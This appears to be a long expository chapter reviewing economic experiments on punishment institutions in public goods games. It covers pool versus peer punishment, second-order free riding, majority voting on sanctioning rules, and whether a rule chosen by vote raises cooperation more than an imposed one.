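Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, tested the predictions on 100 people in fixed groups of five. In each round, a participant could take €0.40 and stay out, or join a game in which contributing cost €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided the result among all players. In pool punishment, players could pay €0.50 for a "police" before seeing what the others had contributed, and every offender then lost €1 for each player who had paid. Peer punishment cost the punisher €0.50 per target and each target €1. After two practice games, the groups played ten rounds in which only free riders faced punishment, then fifteen in which players who contributed but did not punish also faced it.

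Eight groups had both systems. On average, most members paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment never had three or more users in any of those rounds. Before second-order punishment began, people already used the police slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts that peer punishment dominates at that stage. Because the rounds with second-order punishment always came later, some of the increase in police use may also reflect practice. The pattern was similar in the six groups that had only the police, where members rarely paid for it until non-payers faced fines.

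This stability was expensive. If all five players contribute and nobody punishes, each earns €1.05 a round. If all five also pay for the police, each earns €0.55, only 15 cents more than by staying out. In the groups with only the police, average earnings fell by about a third after second-order punishment began. Everyone would have gained by abolishing the police together, but a single member who stopped paying while the other four continued would have saved €0.50 and been fined €4. That fine is far larger than deterrence requires. Traulsen and colleagues deliberately kept the police expensive to test whether people preferred the stable system or the efficient one, so the size of the loss is little evidence of what enforcement has to cost.

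*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) separated the two rules more cleanly by testing each on different students. It divided 238 students into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Before each round, every student either stayed out or chose a game with no punishment, peer punishment or pool punishment. Students played only with those who had chosen the same game. In nine groups, the punishment fund fined only free riders, and none of these groups settled on pool punishment. In the other nine, the fund also fined non-payers, and six groups settled on pool punishment. Students contributed in 49% of all decisions in the first nine groups and 88% in the other nine.

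The students mostly behaved like the imitators in the model. They changed strategy 2,850 times, and 71% of those changes were to a strategy that had just earned more in their group. But they had only 15 seconds to decide and saw everyone's payoffs, which made imitation the easy option.

The experiment also measured the gain from second-order free riding. In the groups whose fund fined non-payers, students in the peer-punishment game earned 3.78 units a round if they punished and 4.77 if they contributed without punishing. Average earnings under the two systems were nearly equal, at 4.46 units for pool punishment and 4.49 for peer punishment, because some free riding persisted under peer punishment and removed most of its theoretical advantage.

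People may still need experience before they accept the stricter fund. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) reports that participants in a 2014 study by Hilbe and colleagues at first tended to choose a fund that spared non-payers.

### Whom to fine first when money is short

In both experiments, one payment was enough to fine every offender in the game. Ozono and colleagues instead used a fund that could run out. Their participants, 288 students over two experiments, played the running example in fixed groups of four for 15 rounds. After deciding on their contributions, players received 9 more tokens each and chose how many to give to the punishment fund. The fund took tokens from the worst offender until that player had none left, then moved to the next worst, and stopped when the fund was empty.

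In the first experiment, the fund spent one token for every token it took away. It could hold at most 36, which is less than the 44 tokens a lone free rider earns. The researchers compared four rules for spending this money:

| Whom the fund punished | Payments to the fund | Contributions to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders only | Low | Low |
| Free riders first, then non-payers | Low | Low |
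| Non-payers first, then free riders | High | High |
| Non-payers only | High | Low |

The fund exists to punish free riders, but it did this better when it first punished people who hadn't paid into it. Nearly everyone then paid, which left few non-payers to punish and plenty of money to punish free riders. When the fund punished free riders first, it ran out of money before it got to the non-payers. People then stopped paying, and soon the fund couldn't punish free riders either.

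A smaller game shows why payment can sustain itself. Four members hold 1 token each and can give it to a fund that punishes only those who don't give. If three pay, the fund can take 3 tokens from the one who didn't, who ends with −2 while each payer ends with 0. If only one pays, the fund can take just a third of a token from each of the other three, who are still better off not paying. Each additional payer gives the fund more money and leaves it fewer members to punish. Everyone paying and nobody paying are therefore both equilibria, and the members face a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. Paying is also the safer choice, because the fund never punishes a member who pays in full.

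In the second experiment, each token in the fund could take away three. The order of punishment then stopped mattering, because the fund had enough left to punish non-payers after punishing free riders. Under the rule that put free riders first, every group contributed everything from the fourth round to the last. Punishing free riders alone still produced lower payments and lower contributions. Neither experiment showed higher group profits under the rules that brought the most cooperation, because members kept paying into the fund long after there was no one left to punish.

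Under the rule that punished only non-payers, members paid the fund to avoid punishment but cooperated little, and their groups earned less than those under either of the rules that failed to raise payments. Whoever controls such a fund and keeps the surplus has a reason to prefer this rule, so it matters whether members can choose or replace their enforcer.

### When one punisher is enough

Some enforcement needs no fund because a single member can do all of it. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) studied this case with 216 students in Zurich. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of four and gave one member the chance to steal 50 units from each of the others. If at least one victim paid to intervene, all three got their money back and, from round 16 on, the thief also lost 60 units.

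When intervening costs 25, a victim gains by doing it if nobody else will, but gains more if somebody else does. For three victims with equal costs who can't communicate, the symmetric equilibrium is to intervene with a probability p that makes both choices equally good:

25 = 50 × (1 − p)².

This gives p ≈ 0.29 and a 65% chance that at least one victim acts. In other groups, the cost was 55, so the punisher lost money even when the intervention succeeded.

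Diekmann and Przepiorka then made the cost of punishing unequal. It stayed at 25 or 55 for one victim and rose by 10 for the other two. Thieves were punished more often, even though punishment had become more expensive on average.

| Costs of the three victims | Thefts punished | Thefts punished by exactly one victim | Stealing when thieves risked the 60-unit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 | 73% | 50% | 39% |
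| 25, 35, 35 | 81% | 66% | 21% |
| 55, 55, 55 | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| 55, 65, 65 | 60% | 53% | 41% |

Because punishing cost some victims less than others, group members could tell who should act, and they mostly left it to the victim with the lowest cost. They did this without discussion, even though the groups changed every round. As a result, fewer thefts went unpunished, and less was wasted by several victims paying for the same result.

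When punishing costs 25 units, the punisher gains 25 units from each intervention, so the arrangement can last among selfish agents. When it costs 55, the punisher loses 5 units each time, and the arrangement depends on people who are willing to pay to punish a thief. An agent that learns only from its own earnings would probably give up the role. Where no member stands out, the group needs another way to decide who will punish and who will pay.

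## What a majority vote adds

A group can settle both matters by voting. Suppose the four agents in the running example vote on a rule under which each pays the 2-token fee for an enforcer, whose fines are large enough to deter both free riding and skipping the fee. Three agents currently contribute and the fourth free rides. Under the rule, all four would contribute and pay the fee, so each would earn 30 tokens. The three contributors now earn 24 tokens each, so they vote for the rule, while the free rider, which now earns 44, votes against it. The rule passes three to one and binds all four.

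The free rider loses 14 tokens a round and the three contributors gain 6 each, so the group gains 4 in total. If joining were voluntary, the free rider would stay out, pay no contribution, fee or fine, and keep its 44 tokens. The other three would earn 22 each, because they would pay for an enforcer that had power only over them.

### What the voters expect without the rule

These votes assume that, without the rule, three agents would go on contributing and one would go on free riding. Other expectations give other results:

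| Free riders without the rule | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Votes for and against 30 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | – | 0–4 |
| One | 24 | 44 | 3–1 |
| Two | 16 | 36 | 2–2 |
| Three | 8 | 28 | 4–0 |
| Four | – | 20 | 4–0 |

A group that expects full cooperation votes against the rule to avoid the fee. Two free riders can block the rule because a tie is not a majority. If there are three free riders, even they would earn more under the rule, so it passes unanimously. Contributions usually fall when people repeat the game. A free rider that looks ahead should therefore probably compare the 30 tokens it would earn under the rule with the 20 it would earn after contributions collapse, rather than with the 44 it earns while others still contribute, and vote for the rule.

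Selfish reinforcement learners can also learn to vote this way. Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences in the public goods game*, simulated groups of five agents with 100 tokens each. An agent gained 70 tokens by keeping all of its tokens instead of contributing them. The agents chose by simple majority between no punishment, a mild scheme (a fee of 5 and a fine of 50) and a severe one (a fee of 20 and a fine of 90). Only the severe fine exceeds the gain from free riding. Groups of selfish agents chose it 82% of the time and earned about 125 tokens a round, against about 100 without punishment. Groups whose agents also preferred to earn more than one another never chose punishment. Those agents had kept free riding even under severe fines, so the scheme only cost them tokens.

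The agents had first spent 1,500 rounds under institutions that the program picked at random, which gave them the experience to compare all three. The simulation shows that learners can recognise a profitable rule, but because every agent in a group had the same preferences, it gives little evidence about what happens when a majority overrules a minority.

### Why volunteers refuse to start without everyone

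Voluntary joining can still produce an organisation, but it has to be large enough to pay its members. Suppose s agents join, contribute 20 tokens each and pay the fee of 2, while the rest free ride. Each contribution returns 8 tokens to every agent, so a member earns 8s − 2. Joining beats universal free riding when

8s − 2 > 20,

which requires s to be at least three. Two members would earn 14 each, three would earn 22 and four would earn 30.

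When there are three selfish members, each has a reason to stay, because if one leaves and the other two then give up, its income drops from 22 tokens to 20. A fourth member removes that reason, since any member can then leave and earn 44 tokens instead of 30 while the other three carry on. Selfish agents should therefore end up with three members and one free rider, and each member would earn more as the free rider.

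Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, modelled this as a game in three stages. Players first say, simultaneously, whether they are willing to join an organisation that punishes any member who contributes less than everything. The volunteers then learn how many they are, and each accepts or rejects the organisation. It starts only if all of them accept. Finally, everyone contributes. Members share the organisation's cost, and it cannot punish anyone who did not volunteer. In the paper's notation, an organisation of s members pays if

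a × s × w − c/s > w,

where w is the endowment, a is the return on a contributed token and c is the total cost.

One version of their experiment matched the running example, with four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, except that the members shared a total cost of 2 instead of paying 2 each. Three members then earn 23.33 tokens each and four earn 31.50 each, so the minimum is again three. Equilibria exist with three members, with four and with no organisation. To hold out for four, however, three volunteers must be willing to turn down 23.33 tokens each and take 20, which a selfish player who thinks only about the current round would not do.

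A player who dislikes being worse off than others might. Kosfeld and colleagues use a standard model of inequality aversion, in which a player's satisfaction is its own payoff minus α/3 times the total amount by which the other three are ahead. An outsider earns 44 tokens, 20.67 more than each of the three members. A member therefore prefers to reject the organisation when

23.33 − (α/3) × 20.67 < 20,

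or when α is above about 0.48. A player with an α of 0.5 feels the loss of a token about as much as an average lead of 2 tokens by the others, which is not an extreme degree of envy. In the running example, where each member pays the full 2 tokens, refusing costs only 2 and an α of about 0.27 is enough.

In this version, 44 people in Amsterdam played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Once an organisation had started, the computer contributed its members' whole endowments, so the experiment tested whether people would bind themselves and not whether fines worked. An additional treatment with real fines slowed learning but otherwise made no significant difference. At least one player volunteered in every round, and the volunteers then decided as follows:

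| Volunteers | Times this happened | Organisation started |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 0% |
| Two | 34 | 3% |
| Three | 65 | 23% |
| Four | 114 | 69% |

When three players volunteered, the organisation would have been profitable for every member, yet the volunteers rejected it more than three-quarters of the time. Of the 95 organisations that did start, 79 included all four players. On average, volunteers gave a 65% probability to all four volunteering and only 22% to exactly three, so they had not reached this outcome by misjudging one another.

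Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness. But the same four people played together for 20 rounds, so the volunteers may also have refused in order to press the outsider into joining next time. In a second version of the experiment, with a return of 0.65, three volunteers went ahead 37% of the time. This result fits both explanations, because refusing cost the volunteers far more than in the first version.

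The option to organise raised average contributions to 10.6 tokens, from 5.0 in a comparison group that played the plain game. Contributions in that group fell from 12.4 in the first round to 0.7 in the last, while with organisations they rose from 9.8 to a peak of 15.3 in round 18. With the higher return, the increase over all rounds was small and not statistically significant, partly because people without organisations already contributed a lot.

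### Who can block a rule and who must follow it

Because acceptance had to be unanimous, one rejection was enough to stop the organisation even when all four players had volunteered, and this happened in 31% of such cases. If the four decided independently, each must have accepted about 91% of the time. With the same decisions, a rule requiring only three acceptances would have started the organisation in about 96% of cases, though people might vote differently under that rule. The problem also shrank with practice, and groups with four volunteers went ahead 94% of the time in the last five rounds.

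The rules for choosing an institution differ in who can stop it and in whom it binds:

| Rule | Who can block it | Who must follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Half the members together | Everyone |
| Unanimity of the whole group | Any member | Everyone |
| Unanimity of the volunteers | Any volunteer | The volunteers |
| Median of proposals | No single member | Everyone |
| Voting with one's feet | Nobody | Those who join |

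If the whole group must agree, the free rider in the running example can veto the rule and keep its 44 tokens. The others can buy its consent with at least 14 tokens, the amount it would lose under the rule. The three contributors would gain 18 tokens between them, so each could pay the free rider 5 and still come out 1 ahead. A majority vote lets them pass the rule more quickly and without this payment, which leaves the free rider worse off.

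Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, gave reinforcement learners a veto of this kind. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between agents according to what they do. The contract can also transfer reward on signing, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward they get for it. In a two-player example, a defector owes the other player 1.5 units of reward, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does.

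Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem is that, if agents can propose any such contract and can observe everything in the game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would not carry out.) The veto does not prevent this because agents that reject the contract fall back on the equilibrium of the original game, where everybody free rides. In the running example, each would then earn 20 tokens, so any agent accepts a contract that leaves it with at least that much. If enforcement costs nothing, full contribution produces 128 tokens, but the proposer can use the signing payment to leave the other three agents with 20 each and keep 68 for itself, which Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge is unfair. A majority vote on a uniform rule would give each agent 32, but a majority that could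 also vote on payments might be no more generous than the proposer.

When agents vote on a number, the median proposal can bind everyone, as it does for catch limits in Gupta and colleagues' simulated commons. An extreme proposal has no more influence than a moderate one on the same side of the median. In the running example, if all four agents must contribute the same amount x, each earns 20 + 0.6x. Even a selfish agent therefore proposes 20 tokens, and the group needs only a way to enforce the result.

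*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested the median rule in a game where groups drew in turn on a shared pool. Each member of a group of five could take up to 20 units from the pool, which held 100. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. Otherwise later groups got nothing. There was an 80% chance of a next group, but it could not repay the people who had spared the pool, so selfish players would vote to take everything.

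When each person decided alone, 68% took 10 units or fewer, yet only 4 of 18 pools survived the first generation. When the median proposal set everyone's share, all 20 pools survived every generation. If moderate players take 10 units and greedy ones take 20, a pool without a vote refills only when all five players are moderate. If 68% of players are moderate, this happens about 15% of the time. Under the median rule, three moderate players out of five are enough, which happens about 81% of the time.

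The rest of the improvement came from the proposals themselves, since 88% of people proposed 10 units or fewer when they voted. A person who holds back alone may lose money for nothing, but a low proposal costs the proposer money only if the others have to hold back too.

The balance between these two effects depends on the situation, as Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, found in a similar game with a limit of 40 units. They repeatedly drew random groups from their participants' decisions. They also took the decisions of people who had chosen freely and recounted them by the median rule, which isolates the effect of the counting:

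| What players knew about the limit | Free choice, pools refilled | Same choices, median rule | Actual voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40 units | 19.1% | 32.8% | 90.3% |
| Between 30 and 50 units | 8.1% | 55.8% | 78.3% |

When the limit was known, most of the improvement came from people proposing less than they would have taken, but when the limit was uncertain, most of it came from the rule for counting votes.

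Hauser and colleagues also ran a version in which the vote bound only three of the five players and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84% under the full one. If every generation faced the same risk, about 76% and 99% of pools, respectively, would survive each generation. A partial vote was much better than none, but two unbound players were enough to ruin the resource in the long run. The experiment had no punishment, so it shows the effect of binding everyone when compliance is automatic.

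### A vote between two authorities

*Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that compared majority voting with voting with one's feet. Participants chose between two punishing authorities. One fined only free riders, and the other also fined people who had not paid for the authority. Participants did not vote on whether to have punishment at all.

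The participants were 125 first-year biology students in Kiel, in 25 groups of five. They played the same basic game as in Traulsen and colleagues' police experiment, in which staying out paid €0.40, contributing cost €0.50 and the multiplier was 3.1. Before contributing, players decided whether to pay a policing tax and learned whether anyone had paid it. If at least one player paid, the authority was established and took €1 for each offence.

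The tax was much cheaper than in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment because the payers shared a nearly fixed cost. With i payers, each paid €0.05 + €0.45/i for the lenient authority and €0.05 + €0.50/i for the strict one. If all five players contributed and paid for the strict authority, each paid €0.15 in tax and earned €0.90. Under the lenient authority, each player wanted somebody else to pay. In the symmetric equilibrium for a single round, each player pays with probability 25.6%, at least one of the five pays about 77% of the time, and average earnings are €0.73. The strict authority should therefore be more stable and more profitable.

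Before any choice, every group played ten rounds under each authority. In the second half of these rounds, the results were:

| | Lenient authority | Strict authority |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed to the public good | 61.4% | 96.5% |
| Paid the tax | About 9% | About 88% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.63 | €0.86 |

Fifteen groups then held a secret ballot, and the majority's choice applied to all five members for the remaining 15 rounds. In the other ten groups, each player picked an authority before every round and played only with those who had picked the same one.

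| | Majority vote | Voting with one's feet |
|---|---|---|
| Groups favouring the strict authority at the start | 12 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| Choices or rounds under the strict authority | 80.0% | 35.6% |
| Contributed to the public good | 93.2% | 64.5% |
| Average earnings per round | €0.86 | €0.64 |

All ten groups that voted with their feet had earned more under the strict authority, but eight of them initially chose the lenient one. Of the 15 groups that held a ballot, 14 chose the authority under which they had earned more. In questionnaires, people who had voted with their feet said they hoped everyone would eventually play fair without the strict authority. None of their groups cooperated in all 15 rounds without paying taxes, and only one of the ballot groups did.

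The gap in choices between the ballot groups and those voting with their feet narrowed over time. Among those voting with their feet, support for the strict authority rose from 19.6% in the first five rounds to 54.8% in the last five. By the final round, six of the ten groups had a majority for it, and the difference from the ballot groups was no longer statistically significant. Average earnings, however, had not risen significantly.

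### The voting rule or the length of the commitment

Hilbe and colleagues call the advantage of the ballot a "democracy premium", but the two treatments differed both in who decided and in how long the decision lasted. The ballot fixed the authority for 15 rounds, while a player voting with their feet could switch after one. At the earnings of the earlier rounds, choosing the wrong authority costs a ballot group about €3.45 per member over the whole period. For a player choosing afresh each round, the same mistake costs around €0.23 before they can correct it, so they risk little by trying the lenient authority. Hilbe and colleagues name both the longer commitment and the ability to bind others as possible causes of the premium, but their design cannot separate the two effects.

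Voting with one's feet also changed how many people played together, which affected what they earned. Anyone who chose the strict authority alone had nobody to play with and received €0.40. If two people chose it and both contributed and paid the tax, each earned €0.75. If five did so, each earned €0.90, because more people shared the policing costs. Players who meant to fund the strict authority therefore did better if they moved to it together, but they could not talk to each other.

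Small communities also had less need for an authority. Among three players, a contribution of €0.50 returns about €0.52 to the person who made it, so contributing pays whatever the others do. When a group of five split into three and two, neither part faced a social dilemma. Some players may have picked the lenient authority for that reason, although the low earnings suggest that few realized this.

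Two other experiments partly separate the effect of binding everyone from the effect of a long commitment. In Hauser and colleagues' game, the full and partial votes each lasted for one decision and differed only in how many people they bound, so the large gap in survival must have come from binding everyone. Kosfeld and colleagues' players could reconsider every round, yet with practice they nearly always agreed to bind themselves once all four had volunteered. People evidently do not need a long commitment to accept a rule that binds the others too. But neither experiment offered a choice between a lenient and a strict authority, so we cannot tell from them how much of the 12-to-3 vote in Kiel came from the 15-round term.

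Separating the effect of the voting rule from that of the length of commitment would take two more treatments, one in which groups vote by majority before every round and one in which each player chooses a community once and stays in it for all 15. If groups that voted every round still chose the strict authority, the voting rule would explain most of that choice. The length of commitment would explain most of it if players who chose a community for good also chose the strict authority. Voting every round would also give members regular chances to repeal the authority, which the Kiel ballot did not allow.

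## What people vote for, and whether voting itself raises cooperation

The students in Kiel chose between two punishing authorities, so none of them could vote against punishment. When a ballot includes the option of no punishment, people often choose it. Voting could also affect how people respond to the rule they chose. They might comply with a fine more readily because they had voted for it, or the fine might raise contributions by the same amount whoever introduced it.

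### Votes against punishment

In *Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation*, Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021) compared a public goods game with peer punishment to one without it, then had participants vote on which they preferred for the future. People often punished one another when they could, but a clear majority voted for the game without punishment. Botelho and colleagues conclude that people judge an institution by the wealth it generates.

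Peer punishment can easily lose a vote if people judge it by what they earned under it. Fehr and Gächter's groups at first earned less with punishment than without it, so someone who voted after a short trial would remember mostly the losses.

People may also prefer rewards to punishment. Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2010), in *Choosing the Stick or the Carrot*, let groups decide whether to add peer rewards or peer punishment to a public goods game. Groups typically voted for rewards, although punishment was better at sustaining contributions. Rewards probably appeal to people who expect to free ride now and then, because they would only miss a bonus instead of losing money they already had. But members have to keep paying rewards while everyone contributes, whereas the threat of punishment costs nothing until someone free rides.

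### Formal fines that people set at zero

Kamei and Tabero (2022), in *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, had groups of three vote between peer punishment and formal fines. Each player received 20 points a round, and every contributed point returned 0.6 points to each of the three. After four rounds without sanctions, the group chose by majority vote, and it voted again every four rounds until round 24. Under peer punishment, a player could spend one point to take 3 points from another, or 5.5 in a stronger version. Under formal fines, each player paid a fixed 4 points a round, and before every round the members voted on a fine of 0 to 1.2 points for each point withheld. The median vote set the fine.

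Withholding a point gains a player 0.4, so a fine of 0.4 or more makes contributing the better choice. A fine of exactly 0.4 is enough because the offender also pays a share of the cost of imposing it. Selfish players should choose such a fine, contribute everything and earn 36 − 4 = 32 points each after paying the system's fixed cost. If they pay for the system but set the fine too low, they should contribute nothing and earn 20 − 4 = 16. Even a selfish voter has a reason to try peer punishment, because it has no fixed cost and players could earn the full 36 if the threat alone kept everyone contributing.

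In some groups, the three players were individuals. In others, each player was a team of three people who discussed their decisions by computer chat and earned the same amount as an individual would.

| | Individuals, weaker punishment | Individuals, stronger punishment | Teams, weaker punishment | Teams, stronger punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for peer punishment | 47% | 53% | 63% | 46% |
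| Votes on the fine that favoured zero | 64% | 54% | 34% | 28% |
| Formal-fine rounds with a fine of zero | 71% | 57% | 26% | 14% |
| Average earnings, formal fines | 22.9 | 24.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| Average earnings, peer punishment | 24.8 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 30.9 |

Players divided almost evenly between the two systems, but most individuals who had formal fines then voted to set them at zero. Their groups still paid 4 points per person each round for the system, even though it imposed no fines. Some of them may have paid this to avoid peer punishment, since the ballot offered no option without sanctions.

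Majority rule strengthened this tendency. If each of three people independently votes for a zero fine with probability 0.64, the chance that at least two of them do so, which makes zero the median, is

0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 ≈ 0.70,

very close to the 71% in the table. Counting votes this way helps whichever option most people favour, good or bad. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) call this the behavioural public choice theorem.

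Kamei and Tabero attribute the teams' better choices to discussion, in which a member who has seen the better answer can persuade the other two. Vote counting can't explain the result, because if team members had held the individuals' views and voted without talking, their teams would have backed a zero fine about 70% of the time, but they did so 34% of the time. Teams also contributed more than individuals when the fine was too low to deter anyone (15.1 points against 7.5), so discussion seems to have affected their contributions as well as their votes.

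In comparison groups that never had sanctions, individuals earned an average of 27.7 points and teams 28.0. Individuals earned less than this under both versions of formal fines and under the weaker peer punishment, and more only under the stronger peer punishment. Even then, they earned less than the comparison groups for the first eight rounds after voting began, and under the weaker punishment they earned less for sixteen. Given these earnings, the majority that Botelho and colleagues found seems less likely to reflect a failure to understand punishment.

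Players whose groups had tried both systems tended to vote for the one that had earned them more. But earnings only partly explain the votes, and results for individuals differ between experiments. In an earlier American study with groups of five, Kamei and colleagues (2015) found that almost all individuals set fines large enough to deter free riding. Kamei and Tabero suggest that country or group size may explain the difference.

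### Groups made up of low contributors

People's votes also depend on how much they contribute. When Ertan, Page and Putterman let people vote repeatedly on whom members could punish, those who had contributed less than average were less likely to allow the punishment of low contributors. This can be self-interest in a mixed group, because a lone free rider loses from enforcement. But if everyone in the group free rides, they all gain from enforcement, so self-interested members should all vote for it.

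Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, tested this with students in Sweden. The students first played four rounds of a plain public goods game in groups of four, with 10 units each and a multiplier of 2. In each of ten sessions, the researchers then put the four lowest contributors into one group and the four highest into another, without telling them why. The low contributors had given an average of 3.3 units and the high contributors 8.7.

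The new groups played under rules that set a minimum contribution and a fine. A player could pay 1 unit to check one randomly drawn groupmate. If the groupmate had given less than the minimum, the checker received 3 units from the common pool and the offender paid the fine. The rules started out weak. After every second round, the players held two plurality votes, one on the minimum and one on the fine, to decide whether to raise it by one unit, lower it by one unit or keep it the same. After 16 rounds, every group played four rounds under fixed weak rules and four under fixed strong ones, in random order, and then four with no rules.

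The averages per player in the last round of each stage were:

| Rules | Low contributors gave | Low contributors earned | High contributors gave | High contributors earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted by the group | 4.6 | 13.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| Weak, fixed | 1.9 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 13.6 |
| Strong, fixed | 7.7 | 16.9 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| None | 2.0 | 12.0 | 5.5 | 15.5 |

Strong rules almost eliminated the difference between groups of low contributors and groups of high contributors. Low contributors gained 5.5 units each when they moved from weak rules to strong ones, while high contributors gained only 3.4. Yet it was the low contributors who failed to vote for strong rules. Groups of high contributors raised the fine at almost every opportunity, and finished with a higher fine than the low group in nine of the ten sessions and an equal fine in the other.

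Eriksson and Strimling think that people are reluctant to make their own habits punishable, even when they would earn more as a result. Another possible explanation is that the groups voted before they had played under strong rules, so the low contributors had to imagine how much everyone's behaviour, including their own, would change. Groups that voted after trying both sets of rules might have chosen differently.

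The low contributors earned less under their own rules because they had voted for weaker rules, so the experiment also doesn't show that people obey a rule less when they have chosen it.

### Why a chosen rule can seem to work better

To find out whether voting itself changes behaviour, researchers need to compare the same rule in groups that chose it and groups that did not. Tyran and Feld (2006) found that fines too small to make contributing profitable worked better when the group had chosen them. With incentives that weak, any extra contributions must come from people's attitudes or from what they expect of one another. Sutter and colleagues, and Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), also found that sanctions had larger effects in groups that had adopted them by vote.

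Comparing groups that voted for a fine with groups that had one imposed can mislead, because groups that vote for a fine differ from those that don't. Suppose half of all people are willing cooperators, who cooperate 80% of the time under a fine, and half are reluctant, who cooperate 40% of the time. Neither type cares who introduced the fine, but the willing ones vote for it and the reluctant ones vote against it. If an experimenter imposes the fine on random groups, cooperation averages 60%. Groups that vote for the fine contain more willing people. If three-quarters of their members are willing, cooperation averages 70%, so voting appears to have added 10 percentage points even though it changed nobody's behaviour.

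This bias is large enough to produce false findings routinely. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, simulated groups of five people whose behaviour did not depend on how they got their rule. The usual test, comparing 50 groups that had voted with 50 that had received a rule at random, gave a significant effect of voting in about 85% of the simulations.

### An experiment that overrode the vote

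Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, found a way round the problem. They had 276 students at Brown University play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new partner from the group drawn at random each round. Two cooperators earned 50 points each and two defectors 40. A defector who met a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. The proposed rule fined such a defector 12 points, which reduced the 60 to 48. The experiment went as follows:

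1. Everyone played ten rounds without the fine.
2. Everyone voted for or against the fine.
3. The computer decided at random whether to count the group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke ties. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether to impose the fine.
4. Each player learned whether the votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it.
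5. Everyone played ten more rounds.

Every player had voted, so the researchers knew who supported the fine even in groups whose votes the computer ignored. They could therefore compare supporters in groups that had chosen the fine with supporters in groups where the computer had imposed it, and do the same for opponents. Whether a group's votes counted was random, so supporters in the two kinds of group should have been alike in every other respect.

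Players stood to gain from the fine, because only 7% of them cooperated by round ten and the fine took nothing from pairs in which both players defected. Even so, 47% voted against it. People who scored higher in mathematics or on a test of strategic reasoning were more likely to vote for it. Dal Bó later reviewed this literature and added a new experiment, which also suggests that people's votes for efficient rules depend on how well they understand the game.

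The shares of players who cooperated in the first round after the vote were:

| | Supporters of the fine | Opponents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group voted for the fine | 82% | 41% | 72% |
| Computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Group voted against the fine | 24% | 15% | 18% |
| Computer withheld the fine | 24% | 4% | 15% |

The last column, which shows 22 points more cooperation under a fine chosen by the group than under an imposed one, is misleading because 76% of the players in groups that chose the fine were supporters, compared with 52% where the computer imposed it. When supporters and opponents are analyzed separately, the vote raised cooperation by 24 points among supporters and had no effect on opponents in that round. Without the fine, it made no significant difference whether the group or the computer had decided.

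In the same figures, cooperation was 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted against it. Roughly 35 of those points came from the fine itself, 15 from having chosen it, and 4 from the greater number of supporters in groups that voted for it.

Among supporters, the advantage of a chosen fine stayed between 20 and 32 points in all ten remaining rounds, although it was not statistically significant in every one. Opponents in groups that chose the fine also cooperated more in a few of the middle rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated.

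### What the vote may have changed

This particular fine left a great deal to expectations. If a player believes that the partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating pays more than defecting when

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 30/32, or about 94%. A slight doubt about the partner is enough to make defecting the better choice. Anything that makes players more confident in one another can therefore have a large effect, and the result of a vote might do that by revealing that other members support the fine.

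Dal Bó and colleagues tested this explanation in further sessions with 148 students. The computer nearly always ignored the votes and imposed the fine, but it told each group either that at least two members had voted for the fine or that at most two had. Supporters who heard "at least two" knew as much about their groupmates' votes as supporters in groups that had chosen the fine, but 62.5% of them cooperated, compared with 82% of supporters in groups where the vote had counted. Information about the others' votes accounts for about a fifth of the effect. They suggest that choosing the fine may have strengthened a norm of cooperation, or given players a common signal to start cooperating.

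One breakdown of the results suggests that democracy doesn't raise cooperation for everyone. Among supporters of the fine with high mathematics scores, 77% cooperated when the fine was chosen by vote and 76% when it was imposed. Among supporters with low scores, 86% cooperated under a chosen fine and 38% under an imposed one. Perhaps people who can work out the benefits of the fine don't need a vote to act on them. However, the breakdown includes fewer than 90 people, and a similar split by strategic reasoning showed no clear difference.

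The design also allows comparing whole groups that split two against two, because chance decided everything that happened to them after the vote. Over the last ten rounds, cooperation averaged 52% in the tied groups whose votes counted and 44% in those on which the computer imposed the fine. This comparison relies on the fewest assumptions, but it includes only 11 groups, and the difference was not statistically significant.

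### How far the result carries over

Researchers can rarely cancel a vote at random outside the laboratory, but the method in *The Democracy Effect* doesn't require it. The method averages the cooperation rates of supporters and opponents in groups that chose a rule, weighted by each side's share of the whole population. Researchers can then compare this average with the cooperation rate in groups that had the rule imposed on them, even without knowing how those groups' members would have voted.

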